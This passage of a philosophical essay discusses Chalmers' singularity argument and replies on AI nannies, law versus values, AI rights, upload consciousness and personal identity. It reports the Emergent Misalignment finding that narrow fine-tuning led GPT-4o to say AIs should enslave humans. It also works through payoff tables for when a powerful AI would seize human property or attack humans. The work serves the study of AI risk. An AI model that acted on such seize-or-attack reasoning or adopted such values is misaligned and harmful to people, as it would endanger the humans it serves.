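- being open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals

Goertzel argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people are becoming less able to keep watch over it. He thinks an AI nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that reliably brings about a good singularity. He admits that much of his personality rebels against the idea, and compares it to government, which he also dislikes but thinks we need.

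*Nanny AI*, an entry in an online wiki, reports an objection from Muehlhauser and Salamon, who suggested that making a nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of friendly AI. Goertzel's partial answer is that a nanny wouldn't redesign itself radically, so its builders wouldn't have to ensure that its goals survived such changes, which he considers a very hard problem. But they would still have to state the goals, and the ones he lists show how difficult that is. A strong majority of people might oppose worldwide surveillance, in which case the nanny couldn't do its job. It would also have to suppress research on rival AIs while allowing research on the one that will replace it.

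Goertzel sees no reason why an AI nanny would abandon its goals and become a dictator. He argues that the saying "power corrupts" is about human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. His answer follows Hume in treating goals as independent of intelligence. If Kant was right that reason shapes goals, we should expect goals to change in a mind as far above ours as ours are above apes'.

Chalmers called the proposal very interesting but raised a different problem. A nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time a nanny at one level is ready, somebody will probably have built an ordinary AI at the next level, making the nanny obsolete. An enormous worldwide project might get ahead of everyone else, but he doubted that countries could coordinate it. If a breakaway project succeeded before the nanny was complete, the result might be worse than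 if nobody had tried to build a nanny.

Whether he is right depends on whether the extra work takes longer than the gap between levels. Suppose developers reach three successive levels of AI after 10, 15 and 17.5 years, and that turning an AI into a nanny takes three more years at any level. A nanny at the first level is ready in year 13, two years before anyone reaches the second. A nanny at the second level is ready in year 18, half a year after ordinary AI reaches the third. So if progress accelerates, as Chalmers expects, a nanny has to come early. A project ahead of its rivals also has more time, because they will take longer to reach the next level. A nanny that already controlled surveillance systems and robots might also contain a slightly more intelligent system that had neither.

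The objection is harder to answer for the nanny Goertzel describes. If it is as far above us in intelligence as we are above apes, it is well beyond the first AI+, and several generations of ordinary AI+ would probably exist before anyone could build it. A nanny only slightly cleverer than people might be built in time, but it would lack the advantage Goertzel relied on when critics asked how a nanny could notice somebody building a smarter machine. He told them to imagine an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees.

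### The values of language models

The leading AI systems learn from what people have written, so they are not entirely foreign, though they are not human-based in Chalmers' sense. Their developers then train them to behave well. These systems therefore offer some evidence about where a machine's values come from.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. The examples were not about ethics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or malicious answers to a selected set of open-ended questions about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The training didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as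 a computer security class. The difference appeared to be whether the assistant in the examples was deceiving anyone. In a version published in *Nature* in 2026, the group reported rates as high as 50% in some models.

This result fits the Humean view better than the Kantian one, because a small amount of training changed the model's apparent values despite its general intelligence. A Kantian could reply that GPT-4o isn't rational enough to count. The result also shows a risk in Chalmers' suggestion that builders reward the behaviour they want, because training on a narrow kind of behaviour affected values that seemed unrelated.

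Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied how values change with capability. They repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, and checked whether the choices fitted a single scale of preferences. The choices of larger models fitted better, and the preferences of more capable models were more alike. A Kantian would expect clever systems to agree, but the similarity could also come from the models learning from much the same text. Some of the preferences are hard to see as moral discoveries. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which nobody had intended. Forced choices between short descriptions may not reveal much about how a model would act, so the finding is weaker evidence about values than it first appears.

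Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations outside its training. The approach is a partial answer to McCorduck, since people who disagree about values might still accept a procedure for combining them. But they would have to agree on the procedure and on who sits in the assembly.

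## Hanson's view that the conflict with machines is an ordinary conflict between generations

Chalmers' main strategies depend on giving machines good values. Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, thought it would be easier and safer to rely on law, property and payment. People have always had successors who wanted different things and became more powerful than them, and have mostly coped in this way, without controlling what their successors valued. Hanson saw no reason why machines should be different.

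### Pensions and bequests

Hanson counts machines as our descendants in a loose sense, because they come from us and much of their design will resemble ours. He thinks older and younger generations have always come into conflict.

Generations alive at the same time compete for resources. The old are in a weak position because their abilities decline and later generations tend to be more capable. In the extreme, the young could exterminate them. Evolution gave people some sympathy for elderly relatives, but people have still killed the old during severe shortages. Modern economies protect the old better. People save during midlife, and strangers usually pay them the promised retirement income, although crime, fraud, taxes and hyperinflation sometimes reduce it.

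Older generations also want younger ones to stay loyal to a religion, a nation or a set of customs after the older generations are gone. Teaching helps, but its effect can fade quickly, and most of our ancestors of a few centuries ago would probably dislike many of our loyalties. Hanson thinks money could do more. A will could pay heirs for as long as they kept up a custom, and interest would provide plenty of money for the payments, since £1,000 invested at 5% grows to about £17 million in 200 years. But courts enforce few such conditions, because people dislike letting a "dead hand" control the living.

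Hanson sees ordinary conflicts between generations in Chalmers's target article. Chalmers feared that machines would compete with us and act on values we don't share. He also hoped that people would become superintelligent themselves, because he thought living as the inferiors of machines would greatly diminish the significance of our lives. Hanson reads this hope as an older generation refusing to retire.

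Hanson allows that machines might change conflicts between generations. Faster growth could mean more generations alive at once, with larger gaps in ability between them. Copying minds instead of raising new ones from infancy might keep values more similar. If programmers could write values down explicitly, indoctrination might become easier. But he says Chalmers gives no reason to expect a new kind of conflict. He also finds the prediction of superintelligence too weak to be interesting.

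Hanson recommends strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. If courts enforced them simply and consistently, the practice would become so entrenched that our descendants would be afraid to break it, because breaking one kind of contract might weaken the others, and much of society depends on contracts. He compares this with provably friendly AI, which would require strict controls over everyone who builds machines to prove that no descendant could ever hold values we dislike. People would also have to decide whose values to fix. If a generation had succeeded in this three centuries ago, it would have bound us to its views on slavery.

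Hanson had already argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that living among far more capable robots would be like retiring to another country. Retired people have few skills to offer, so when they choose a country, they mostly care whether the locals respect their property. If robots get what they want through voluntary trade, he wrote, "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want". In another post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he repeated his 2010 advice to play down the distinction between machines and people, and to keep the peace among machines with the same institutions that keep it between machines and us. The machines would then have their own reasons to maintain the law that protected us.

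### Chalmers' objections

Chalmers replies that machines would have a far greater power advantage over us than the young have over the old. As a result, humans may not have enough to offer AI+ systems to outweigh what those systems could gain by ignoring the agreement, and the systems may have little reason to respect human law. He had already raised the point about human law in a footnote to the target article, adding that the machines' own laws might protect us no better than our laws protect ants.

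Chalmers thinks both problems depend on what the machines value. If their values are enough like ours, we may have something to offer them and they may care about legal stability. He doubts that even this would be enough, given how invading societies have tended to treat indigenous ones. If their values are very different, we can learn little from evidence about how people behave. He concludes that even on Hanson's route we must make sure machines' values fall within an appropriate range.

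The comparison with invading societies is a serious problem for Hanson's idea that breaking one kind of contract threatens the rest. The United States repeatedly broke treaties with Native American nations while its courts went on enforcing contracts between settlers. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break such a treaty without the other side's consent. Contract law survived because settlers treated these treaties as separate from their own contracts. Hanson could answer that this is why he wants machines and people to live under the same institutions. But people would need to set up those institutions while they were still strong enough to insist on them.

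The comparison also weakens Chalmers' conclusion. Settlers and Native Americans were all human and had much the same basic needs, but the settlers still seized land. So similar values may protect people no more reliably than law does.

### When keeping an agreement pays

An example with invented numbers shows what Hanson's proposal needs. Suppose humans own property worth 100, which a much stronger machine could seize. The fight would destroy a fifth of it, leaving the machine with 80. If it keeps the peace instead, it earns 3 a year from trading with humans. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth 60 today, which is less than the 80 it would get by seizing the property.

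Now suppose the machine also owns property worth 1,000, which is safe because other machines respect the law. If it robs the humans, there is a 5% chance that the law breaks down and the machine loses half of that property, an expected loss of 25. The table shows how this changes its best choice.

| Situation | Gain from seizing | Value of future trade with humans | Expected loss if the law breaks down | Better choice for the machine |
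|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine deals only with humans | 80 | 60 | 0 | Seize |
| Other machines rely on the same law | 80 | 60 | 25 | Keep the peace |
| Other machines treat humans as a special case, so the chance of breakdown is 1% | 80 | 60 | 5 | Seize |
| Humans have nothing left to sell, and the chance is 5% again | 80 | 0 | 25 | Seize |
| The same, but the machine's own property has grown tenfold | 80 | 0 | 250 | Keep the peace |

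Repeated trade alone doesn't protect the humans here, but trade combined with a law that other machines rely on does. In the last row, the humans are safe even with nothing to sell, because their property is small compared with what the machine could lose by taking it. This supports Hanson against the objection that humans will have too little to offer. Human property also gives machines a reason to seize it, so a small share of a rich machine economy may be safer than a large share of a poor one.

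Machines might also have a reason to protect the old that Chalmers doesn't consider. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines soon has more capable successors. A machine that expects to be overtaken may want a law that protects the weak, just as young workers support pensions they will need themselves. This reason disappears if machines can always keep up by upgrading themselves.

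Fast growth makes an agreement harder to sustain. Even if the economy doubled every six months, which is slower than Hanson imagines for the new era, a machine could quadruple its money in a year by investing it, and a steady income of $3 a year would be worth only about $1 today. Future trade with humans would then be worth little to the machine, unless that trade grew as fast as the rest of the economy.

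Machines could also ruin people without breaking any law. A reader commenting on *Chalmers Reply #2* pointed out that a little hyperinflation could wipe out inherited wealth. He also imagined 100 trillion AIs voting, over the objections of ten billion humans, to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. Shared law gives some protection against inflation, because inflation would also hurt machines that had lent money, but none against the oxygen vote, because only living things need to breathe. So law-abiding machines would be enough to keep people safe only if people could also stop the law from changing against them.

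### Giving machines rights

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein later proposed a similar solution in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2024 draft, but they assumed that machines will have goals that conflict with ours. They ask what would stop the two sides from trying to destroy each other. They would prefer to delay powerful AI until it is safe, but doubt that an effective worldwide ban is likely.

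In their model, humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore the AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threats of punishment don't help, because the AI already expects people to shut it down or change its goals. A right not to be shut down doesn't reliably help either, because people would gain by violating it. The two sides also couldn't simply sign a peace treaty, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

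Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges bring each side more than the 5,000 it could gain from a surprise attack. These rights also give the AI something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it. This partly answers Chalmers' worry that AI+ would have little reason to respect human law.

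But peace is less secure than it looks from these numbers. Even after 1,667 exchanges, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. The payoffs are so close that, to choose peace, each side would have to be 99.9% sure that the other would stay peaceful. With 2,000 exchanges ahead, it would have to be more than 50% sure, and with 10,000, about 4%.

The model also leaves out that a gain today is worth more than the same gain later. Salib and Goldstein say that accounting for this would generally just require more exchanges. But if later gains are discounted at a constant rate, even an endless series of them has a limited total value. With their payoffs, cooperation can never be worth 5,000 if the value of each successive exchange falls by more than about 0.06%. If there were one exchange a week, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 3% a year would prefer a surprise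 attack. Larger or more frequent exchanges, or gains that grew over time, would raise this limit.

Salib and Goldstein use the principle of comparative advantage to argue that humans could still have something to offer. The principle is that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour, but she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to take the power supply and let humans starve. So human labour could keep its value for a long time, but only if machines are short of resources that people don't also need.

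They also argue that both sides could gain from a deal, because war destroys resources. Suppose war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. Chalmers' point about power changes the terms of the deal. If the machine has a 99% chance of winning, it can expect about 79% from war, so humans can't hope for more than about 21%. If war would destroy only 1%, they can't hope for more than about 2%. A small share of a vast economy could still provide a comfortable living, as Hanson hoped in 2009. But if the machines keep getting stronger, they can keep demanding a larger share.

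Salib and Goldstein recognise the danger of changes in power. They would deny AIs the right to comprehensive privacy and the right to improve or copy themselves freely, and would stop recognising an AI's contracts and property if it used its wealth to become more able to harm people. They apply their model to AIs of moderate power, which couldn't destroy humanity without some loss or risk. They argue that trade could continue even with machines that are much better than people at everything, but they accept that peace would break down if a machine became powerful enough. At best, their proposal offers some protection while machines are at roughly the AI+ level, a stage that Chalmers expected to last for decades at most.

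As evidence that trade promotes peace, Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that countries that trade more are less likely to fight, and that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who were allowed to buy and sell Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely than the others to support peace at the next election. None of this evidence involves a gap in power as large as the one between AI+ and humans would be. Salib and Goldstein also mention a worrying case, in which Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them came due. Hanson's retired humans would likewise be creditors of a much stronger party, and a large debt can give the debtor a reason to get rid of its creditors.

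### How far the comparison extends

*Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson compares fear of AI to concerns people have often expressed about admitting too many foreigners or giving the next generation too much freedom to change traditions.

A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion*, disputed a comparison between brain emulations and other kinds of AI, because emulations already have values, while developers have to put values into other AI. The same objection applies to comparisons with immigrants and children, who already want to stay alive, own things and get on with their neighbours. Contracts work partly because people want these things. Hanson's view is therefore most convincing if the first AI+ systems are emulated people, and less convincing if developers train them from scratch.

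Chalmers is therefore right that a machine's values matter even on Hanson's route, but they can meet a much lower standard there. A machine that collects prime numbers could be a good neighbour if it cares about the future, needs things it can get by trading, has property it wants to keep, and needs the cooperation of other machines of comparable power. In Hanson's basement scenario, where one machine outgrows everybody over a weekend, no other machine would be strong enough to make it keep its contracts.

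## Whether machines and uploads would be conscious

Chalmers hoped that people would join the superintelligent machines by uploading. But he thought that someone whose only remnant is an upload without experiences has arguably stopped existing, or at best leads "a sort of zombified existence". People would therefore need to know before uploading whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

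A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Most people think this is true of a dog but not of a stone. Whether a system is conscious matters for machines as well as for uploads. Chalmers suggests testing early AI systems in virtual worlds, but says that if those systems were conscious, switching off their world would be a form of genocide. He proposes slowing down its clock instead. We can't use his behavioural measure of intelligence to determine which systems are conscious, and nobody has a "consciousness meter" that could do so.

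### What consciousness requires, and what it is

Philosophers disagree about what a physical system needs to be conscious. Biological theorists, among whom Chalmers counts Searle and Block, think only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think any system with the right causal organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. Chalmers and Dennett are functionalists in this sense.

They disagree about whether complete physical knowledge of a system would tell us everything about its experiences. Chalmers thinks it would not. He uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. She still doesn't know what it is like to see red. Chalmers concludes that consciousness is a *further fact* that we can't deduce from the physical facts alone.

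One can accept this without believing in anything nonphysical. Chalmers distinguishes three positions. A type-A materialist, such as Dennett, denies that there are further facts of any kind. A type-B materialist, such as Block, accepts a gap in what we can work out but still thinks consciousness is physical. A property dualist, such as Chalmers himself, thinks the gap exists because consciousness is a distinct element in nature. Chalmers says most materialists in philosophy are type-B and so accept the gap.

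Whether dualism is true and whether machines could be conscious are largely independent questions, though people are sometimes puzzled when a dualist believes in conscious machines. A property dualist might think that a law of nature connects certain physical states with experiences. That law could apply only to living neurons or to anything organised like a brain, and dualism gives no reason to prefer either version.

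| What a system needs to be conscious | Physical knowledge settles everything | Physical knowledge leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The right organisation | Dennett | Chalmers, Kurzweil |
| The right biology | – | Block |

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers admits that we have no idea how a silicon system could be conscious. But we also have no idea how a system of neurons could be, and we know of no difference in principle that would favour neurons. He therefore thinks we should assume by default that both can be conscious. He supports this with a thought experiment he developed at greater length in the 1990s.

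Tiny robots enter someone's brain. Each one attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it perfectly and takes its place. Every new part interacts with its neighbours just as the old one did, so the person behaves exactly as she would have without the robots, and goes on saying that she is conscious. Eventually no neurons are left. There are three possibilities for her consciousness:

1. It disappears suddenly when the robots replace some particular part.
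2. It fades away over many replacements.
3. It stays throughout.

Chalmers finds sudden disappearance the least plausible. If replacing one neuron ended a person's consciousness, we could replace that neuron's parts one at a time instead. Her consciousness would then either fade over those replacements or disappear with one of them, in which case we could divide that part again. In the end, either her consciousness fades or replacing a single tiny component makes the difference between a rich conscious life and none. A critic could object that a bridge may collapse when one bolt fails, but that bridge has lost something that was holding it up, whereas here the new part does everything the old one did.

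If the consciousness of Chalmers' patient fades, she must at some stage have only part of her former experience. For example, she might see in black and white, yet still pick out ripe tomatoes, admire the sunset and sincerely insist that nothing has changed. Some people blinded by brain damage also insist that they can see, but they walk into furniture. Chalmers' patient makes no mistakes except about her own experience. He finds it hard to believe that a conscious being whose mind works normally could be so badly wrong about this.

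Bostrom had suggested that consciousness might have a quantity as well as a quality, and that the quantity could fall while the quality stayed the same. Chalmers replies by asking how much information the subject's experience contains, such as the number of bits in her visual field. If she ends up without consciousness, this number must start high and end at zero. It either passes through the values in between, which is fading, or skips them, which is sudden disappearance.

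He concludes that she would stay conscious throughout, and that a complete upload would be conscious too. He also argues that the upload would have the same experiences as her. Suppose a silicon copy of her visual system produced blue experiences where her neurons produced red ones, and surgeons installed both with a switch between them. As they flipped the switch, her experience would "dance" between red and blue, but she wouldn't notice, because both systems send the same signals to the rest of her brain. Chalmers finds this implausible as well, and infers that consciousness is an *organisational invariant*, meaning that systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences. Being a computer is also an organisational invariant, since a simulated computer really does compute, but wetness is not, since a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

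The argument applies only to systems that reproduce a brain's organisation, part by part. It also assumes that a computer can reproduce what each part does, which Penrose would deny.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

In his commentary, Prinz summarises this argument, noting that a person who went through gradual replacement would deny that anything had happened to her consciousness. He had objected to the argument earlier, at a seminar with Chalmers and Block. Richard Brown, another commentator, described the seminar in a blog post, *The Singularity, Again*. Prinz thought the argument begged the question against people like himself and Block, who think biology matters for consciousness. The upload says that it is conscious because we have stipulated that it says whatever the original would have said, and Prinz concluded that we could never know whether it was right.

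According to Brown, Chalmers seemed to answer that we should take such reports at face value unless we have a specific reason to doubt them. A biological theorist will say that the loss of all the neurons is a specific reason. The theorist must then accept that a person can be wrong about her own experience although nothing in her thinking has gone wrong. That is awkward, but it does not refute the theory, and someone already convinced that experience needs living cells may accept it.

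Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, few will seriously doubt that these people are conscious, and that doubting it will come to seem like doubting the consciousness of another ethnic group. He is probably right about what people would believe, but they would believe it whether or not it was true, since the friends and relatives would behave the same either way.

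Brown wondered whether a trial upload could help settle the question. You would upload yourself, examine your experiences carefully, and then return to your brain. He thought that if you remembered having been conscious, this would be strong evidence that you had been. Your memory could be mistaken, but so could your memory of having been conscious five minutes ago. Prinz was not persuaded, because the system would have changed so drastically in between. He compared the case with Dennett's view of dreams, on which we wake up with beliefs about experiences that we never had.

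Prinz's argument seems stronger to me. The upload would form the same memories whether or not it was conscious, so the trial would only give you the upload's testimony in a more convincing form. Brown also suggested that while uploaded you could check whether your experience was the same as before, and that if you were conscious you would know. Perhaps you would, but an unconscious upload would report having made the same check with the same result.

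### Dennett's solution to the mystery

Dennett praised the target article as "a cunningly devised intellectual trap". He found it mysterious that Chalmers could be so friendly to thinking machines and still believe that consciousness is a further fact. Awret reports that Dennett took Chalmers' own work on gradual replacement to show that this view is unfounded.

Chalmers finds it incredible that someone's experience could fade or dance while her judgments about it stayed the same. Dennett probably thinks this can't happen because experience is nothing over and above what a brain's processes do. His *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* compares consciousness to fame. Once many people know a singer's name and talk about her, nobody has to find out whether she is also famous. Similarly, he thinks the availability of information throughout the brain is consciousness, rather than a cause of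 it.

Chalmers gives two answers. First, fading and dancing experiences are strange but not logically impossible, and their logical possibility is enough for a gap between the physical facts and the facts about experience. Second, even if they were impossible, the argument would show only that if either a brain or its silicon duplicate is conscious, so is the other. Any gap between neurons and experience would be equally large between silicon and experience, so there is no gap for silicon unless there is already none for neurons, which he puts as "type-A materialism in, type-A materialism out".

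The point about parity is right. A balanced pair of scales shows that two objects weigh the same, but not how much they weigh. Dennett still has an advantage, though, because he can explain why judgments and experiences always match in a healthy mind. Chalmers needs a law of nature to keep them matched, and he has to accept that law without further explanation.

Dennett also offered seven reasons why Chalmers might be clinging to his view, which Chalmers lists as "faith, fame, Freud, and so on". Chalmers calls these hopeless because many people share his reasons for believing in the gap, including Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker, neither of whom distrusts science. This reply answers explanations peculiar to Chalmers, such as a wish for fame, but it doesn't rule out an illusion that affects nearly everybody. Dennett had described the problem elsewhere as "a theorist's illusion"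 that calls for therapy rather than new science. Chalmers allows that a deep enough analysis might reveal such an illusion and says he would like to see Dennett attempt one seriously again.

Chalmers also complains that Dennett misquoted him as saying that it was pointless to give him counterarguments because none could shake his intuition. He says he likes counterarguments very much, but they mustn't assume what they set out to prove. He doesn't supply the words he thinks Dennett got wrong. In practice, his condition may make him nearly as hard to persuade as the remark he disowns would. In the same journal, Dennett (1996) had imagined a scientist who sets aside a "hard" problem of perception and fails to notice that it disappears once the easy problems are solved. Someone who already accepts the gap would object that this example assumes nothing is left over, while Dennett thinks it is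 an assumption to insist that something must be.

Chalmers apologises to Dennett for not citing *Where Am I?* in the target article's discussion of uploading. He says the 1978 story had a significant influence on him. In it, surgeons remove Dennett's brain, which goes on controlling his body by radio. Technicians later build a computer duplicate of the brain and give him a switch between the two. When he flips it, he notices no difference. This scenario is close to the dancing experiment.

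### Kurzweil's leap of faith

Ray Kurzweil's commentary, "Science versus Philosophy in the Singularity", sides with Chalmers. Chalmers reports that Kurzweil accepts that there is a *hard problem* of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes come with experience at all, and separates it from the easy problems of explaining functions such as attention, memory and speech. In Kurzweil's view, we can't deduce that anyone else is conscious from what their body does, so believing it takes a "leap of faith". But he also thinks that machines that appear conscious will almost certainly be conscious. He dismisses zombies, beings that behave like us without having any experience, as "scientifically irrelevant" because nobody could detect one.

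Chalmers takes Kurzweil's position as evidence that he is not alone in combining functionalism with the further-fact view. But Kurzweil's standard, as Chalmers describes it, is looser than his own. Chalmers argues from a machine that copies a brain's organisation, whereas Kurzweil argues from one that seems conscious. A recording of a person crying seems conscious in a small way, and a system that had learned to imitate human conversation might seem so for hours. The resemblance between other people's brains and ours also supports our leap of faith that they are conscious, but a machine with a quite different design lacks that resemblance.

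### Brown's simulated zombies

In "Zombies and Simulation", Brown argued about zombies in a stricter sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* defines them as creatures exactly like us in every physical respect but without conscious experience. Few people think they exist. But if they are even possible, many philosophers reason, then all the physical facts could be in place without consciousness, so consciousness must be something nonphysical. Chalmers has long defended dualism in this way. Brown wanted to show that a materialist can allow for zombies. Chalmers gives an account of the argument that comes to this:

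1. Suppose consciousness is a biological process, as biological materialists think.
2. Then a perfect simulation of a conscious person isn't conscious.
3. If the simulated world has exactly our physics, the simulated person is a physical duplicate of the original.
4. So the simulated person is a zombie, and zombies are possible even though materialism is true.

Chalmers rejects the third step. A perfect simulation of a brain is made of silicon rather than neurons, so it is a functional duplicate of the brain but not a physical one. A biological materialist can accept that a functional duplicate could lack consciousness, because materialism needs only to rule out a physical duplicate that lacks it.

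This seems to conflict with Chalmers' claim that tables in a simulated world are real tables, since simulated neurons should then be real neurons. He can reply that the inhabitants' words refer to different things from ours. A common philosophical example is Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When its people call this liquid "water" they speak truly, even though it isn't water in our sense. Likewise, simulated people would be right to say that they have neurons, even though they have none in our sense.

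Brown's argument therefore depends on what counts as physical. In a comment on a related blog post, *The Matrix and Nonphysical Properties*, he explains that the physics simulated people worked out would not include or predict the computer running their world. If "physical" covers only what they could discover from inside, the simulated person and the original are physically alike, which gives Brown the zombie his argument needs. If it also covers the hardware, they differ physically. The post suggests that materialists could restate their view in terms of the physics outside the simulation, which is close to Chalmers' answer.

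Chalmers grants that the idea has some merit. If biological materialism is true, the underlying nature of the things that play the physical roles affects consciousness, even when the roles are the same. He compares this with Russellian monism, the view that physics describes how matter behaves but not its inner nature, and that this inner nature is the key to consciousness.

Brown also discussed a 1990 piece in which Chalmers imagined creatures whose thinking runs in a separate program from their simulated world. If they opened each other's heads, they would find no brains controlling their behaviour, and would conclude, like Descartes, that mind and body are separate. Brown pointed out that they would conclude this even if they were zombies. Chalmers agrees, and suggests calling the view "process dualism", since it concerns only a distinction between two kinds of process, not experience.

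### Language models and the question of biology

The gradual-replacement argument has little bearing on today's leading AI systems, because a language model doesn't copy the organisation of anybody's brain. At most it removes the objection that nothing on a silicon chip could be conscious. Kurzweil's standard applies more directly but is less useful, because language models learn from billions of sentences in which people describe what they feel, so we should expect them to talk as if they had feelings whether or not they do.

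In his 2023 essay on language models, Chalmers put the chance that the models of the time were conscious at under 10%, but he thought it reasonable to put the chance of conscious successors within a decade at 25% or more. His doubts were mostly functionalist ones about features the models lacked, such as senses and a unified set of goals, rather than about silicon, and developers can add some of those features.

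Such improvements would not persuade someone who thinks that consciousness requires life. In *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad suggests comparing different kinds of evidence by asking how each bears on whether consciousness needs biology. He notes that Chalmers considered carbon-based biology only in passing in his 2023 essay.

The requirement came up again in an exchange between Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith about simulated people. Godfrey-Smith had doubted whether simulated brains could have minds like ours. Chalmers (2024) replied in part that the simulations needn't be perfect, so worries about perfect simulation don't apply. Godfrey-Smith responded in January 2025 that this missed his aim, which was to challenge the usual reasons for thinking that minds can run on any material.

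The reply that a simulation needn't be perfect is harder to combine with gradual replacement. There, Chalmers stipulates that every new part imitates the old one perfectly, which is why the patient can't notice any change. If the parts were only roughly right, she might notice a difference and say so. Chalmers could repeat his answer to Plotnitsky, that a copy only has to match the brain to within its ordinary fluctuations. That would preserve her behaviour, but it would preserve her experience only if experience can't depend on features of living cells that don't affect behaviour. Biological theorists think it may depend on such features.

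## Whether a person would survive uploading

An upload could be conscious and still not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers illustrates this with a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. On his own view of consciousness, the twin would have the same kind of experiences as him. But Chalmers would survive if the twin were killed, and if he himself were killed, the twin's survival would be at best some consolation. So the organisation of a brain may determine what its experiences are like but not whose they are.

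### Four ways to upload

Chalmers thinks destructive uploading may be feasible first. Technicians would freeze a brain, cut it into layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer and load the data into a computer model. Gradual uploading uses the tiny robots from his argument about consciousness, which replace neurons one at a time. Nondestructive uploading leaves the original brain intact. Ideally it would use a scanner that could record the activity of single connections from outside the head, but no such scanner was expected soon when he wrote. In reconstructive uploading, a superintelligence would rebuild someone from brain scans, genes, videos, writings and other people's testimony.

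Which forms of uploading a person could survive depends on what makes somebody the same person over time. Biological theorists say the brain or the organism must stay alive. Psychological theorists say memories and other mental states must continue in the right way. According to closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On the further-fact view, we could know everything about the bodies and minds involved at each moment and still not know who survived.

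The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked 931 professional philosophers about these views. It included a question about teletransportation but not uploading. In teletransportation, a machine destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. The table shows the figures Chalmers reports. The remaining respondents were unsure, were unfamiliar with the issue, thought there was no fact of the matter, or gave some other answer.

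| View of personal identity | Share accepting or leaning towards it | Say teletransportation is survival | Say it is death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | – | 38% | 31% |

A person would have to survive a greater change in uploading than in teletransportation, because uploading replaces the living brain with a different kind of thing. People who think teletransportation kills have at least as much reason to think that destructive uploading does. Support for the view that people survive destructive uploading was therefore probably below 38%.

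### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers gives one argument against surviving destructive uploading and one in favour of it. Both owe a lot to the philosopher Derek Parfit's discussion of teletransportation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the pessimistic argument, a machine uploaded Dave yesterday without harming him, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends. The natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave isn't. Then:

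1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave isn't Dave.
2. If DigiDave isn't Dave in nondestructive uploading, he isn't Dave in destructive uploading.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave isn't Dave.

The second premise is attractive because DigiDave has the same program and the same memories in both cases. It's hard to see how killing the original man in the next room could turn his copy into him.

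On a closest-continuer theory, whether an upload is the original person can depend on whether the original brain survives. Suppose a scanner in Sydney reads Dave's brain and his upload, DigiDave, wakes up in New York. If the scanner destroys the brain as planned, DigiDave is Dave. If it jams after sending the data and the original, BioDave, survives, DigiDave is only a copy, although nothing in New York is any different. Chalmers says some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this.

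Someone could instead deny the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even when BioDave is still alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, then they are the same person. That is hard to accept if one is asleep in Sydney while the other is awake in New York.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission, in which one person splits into two. In one example, surgeons put the two halves of a brain into different bodies, and each half goes on working with much of the original person's character. Parfit thought the original person would not be identical to either resulting person, but would stand in a special relation to both that contains what matters about survival. Dave could likewise survive as BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to both.

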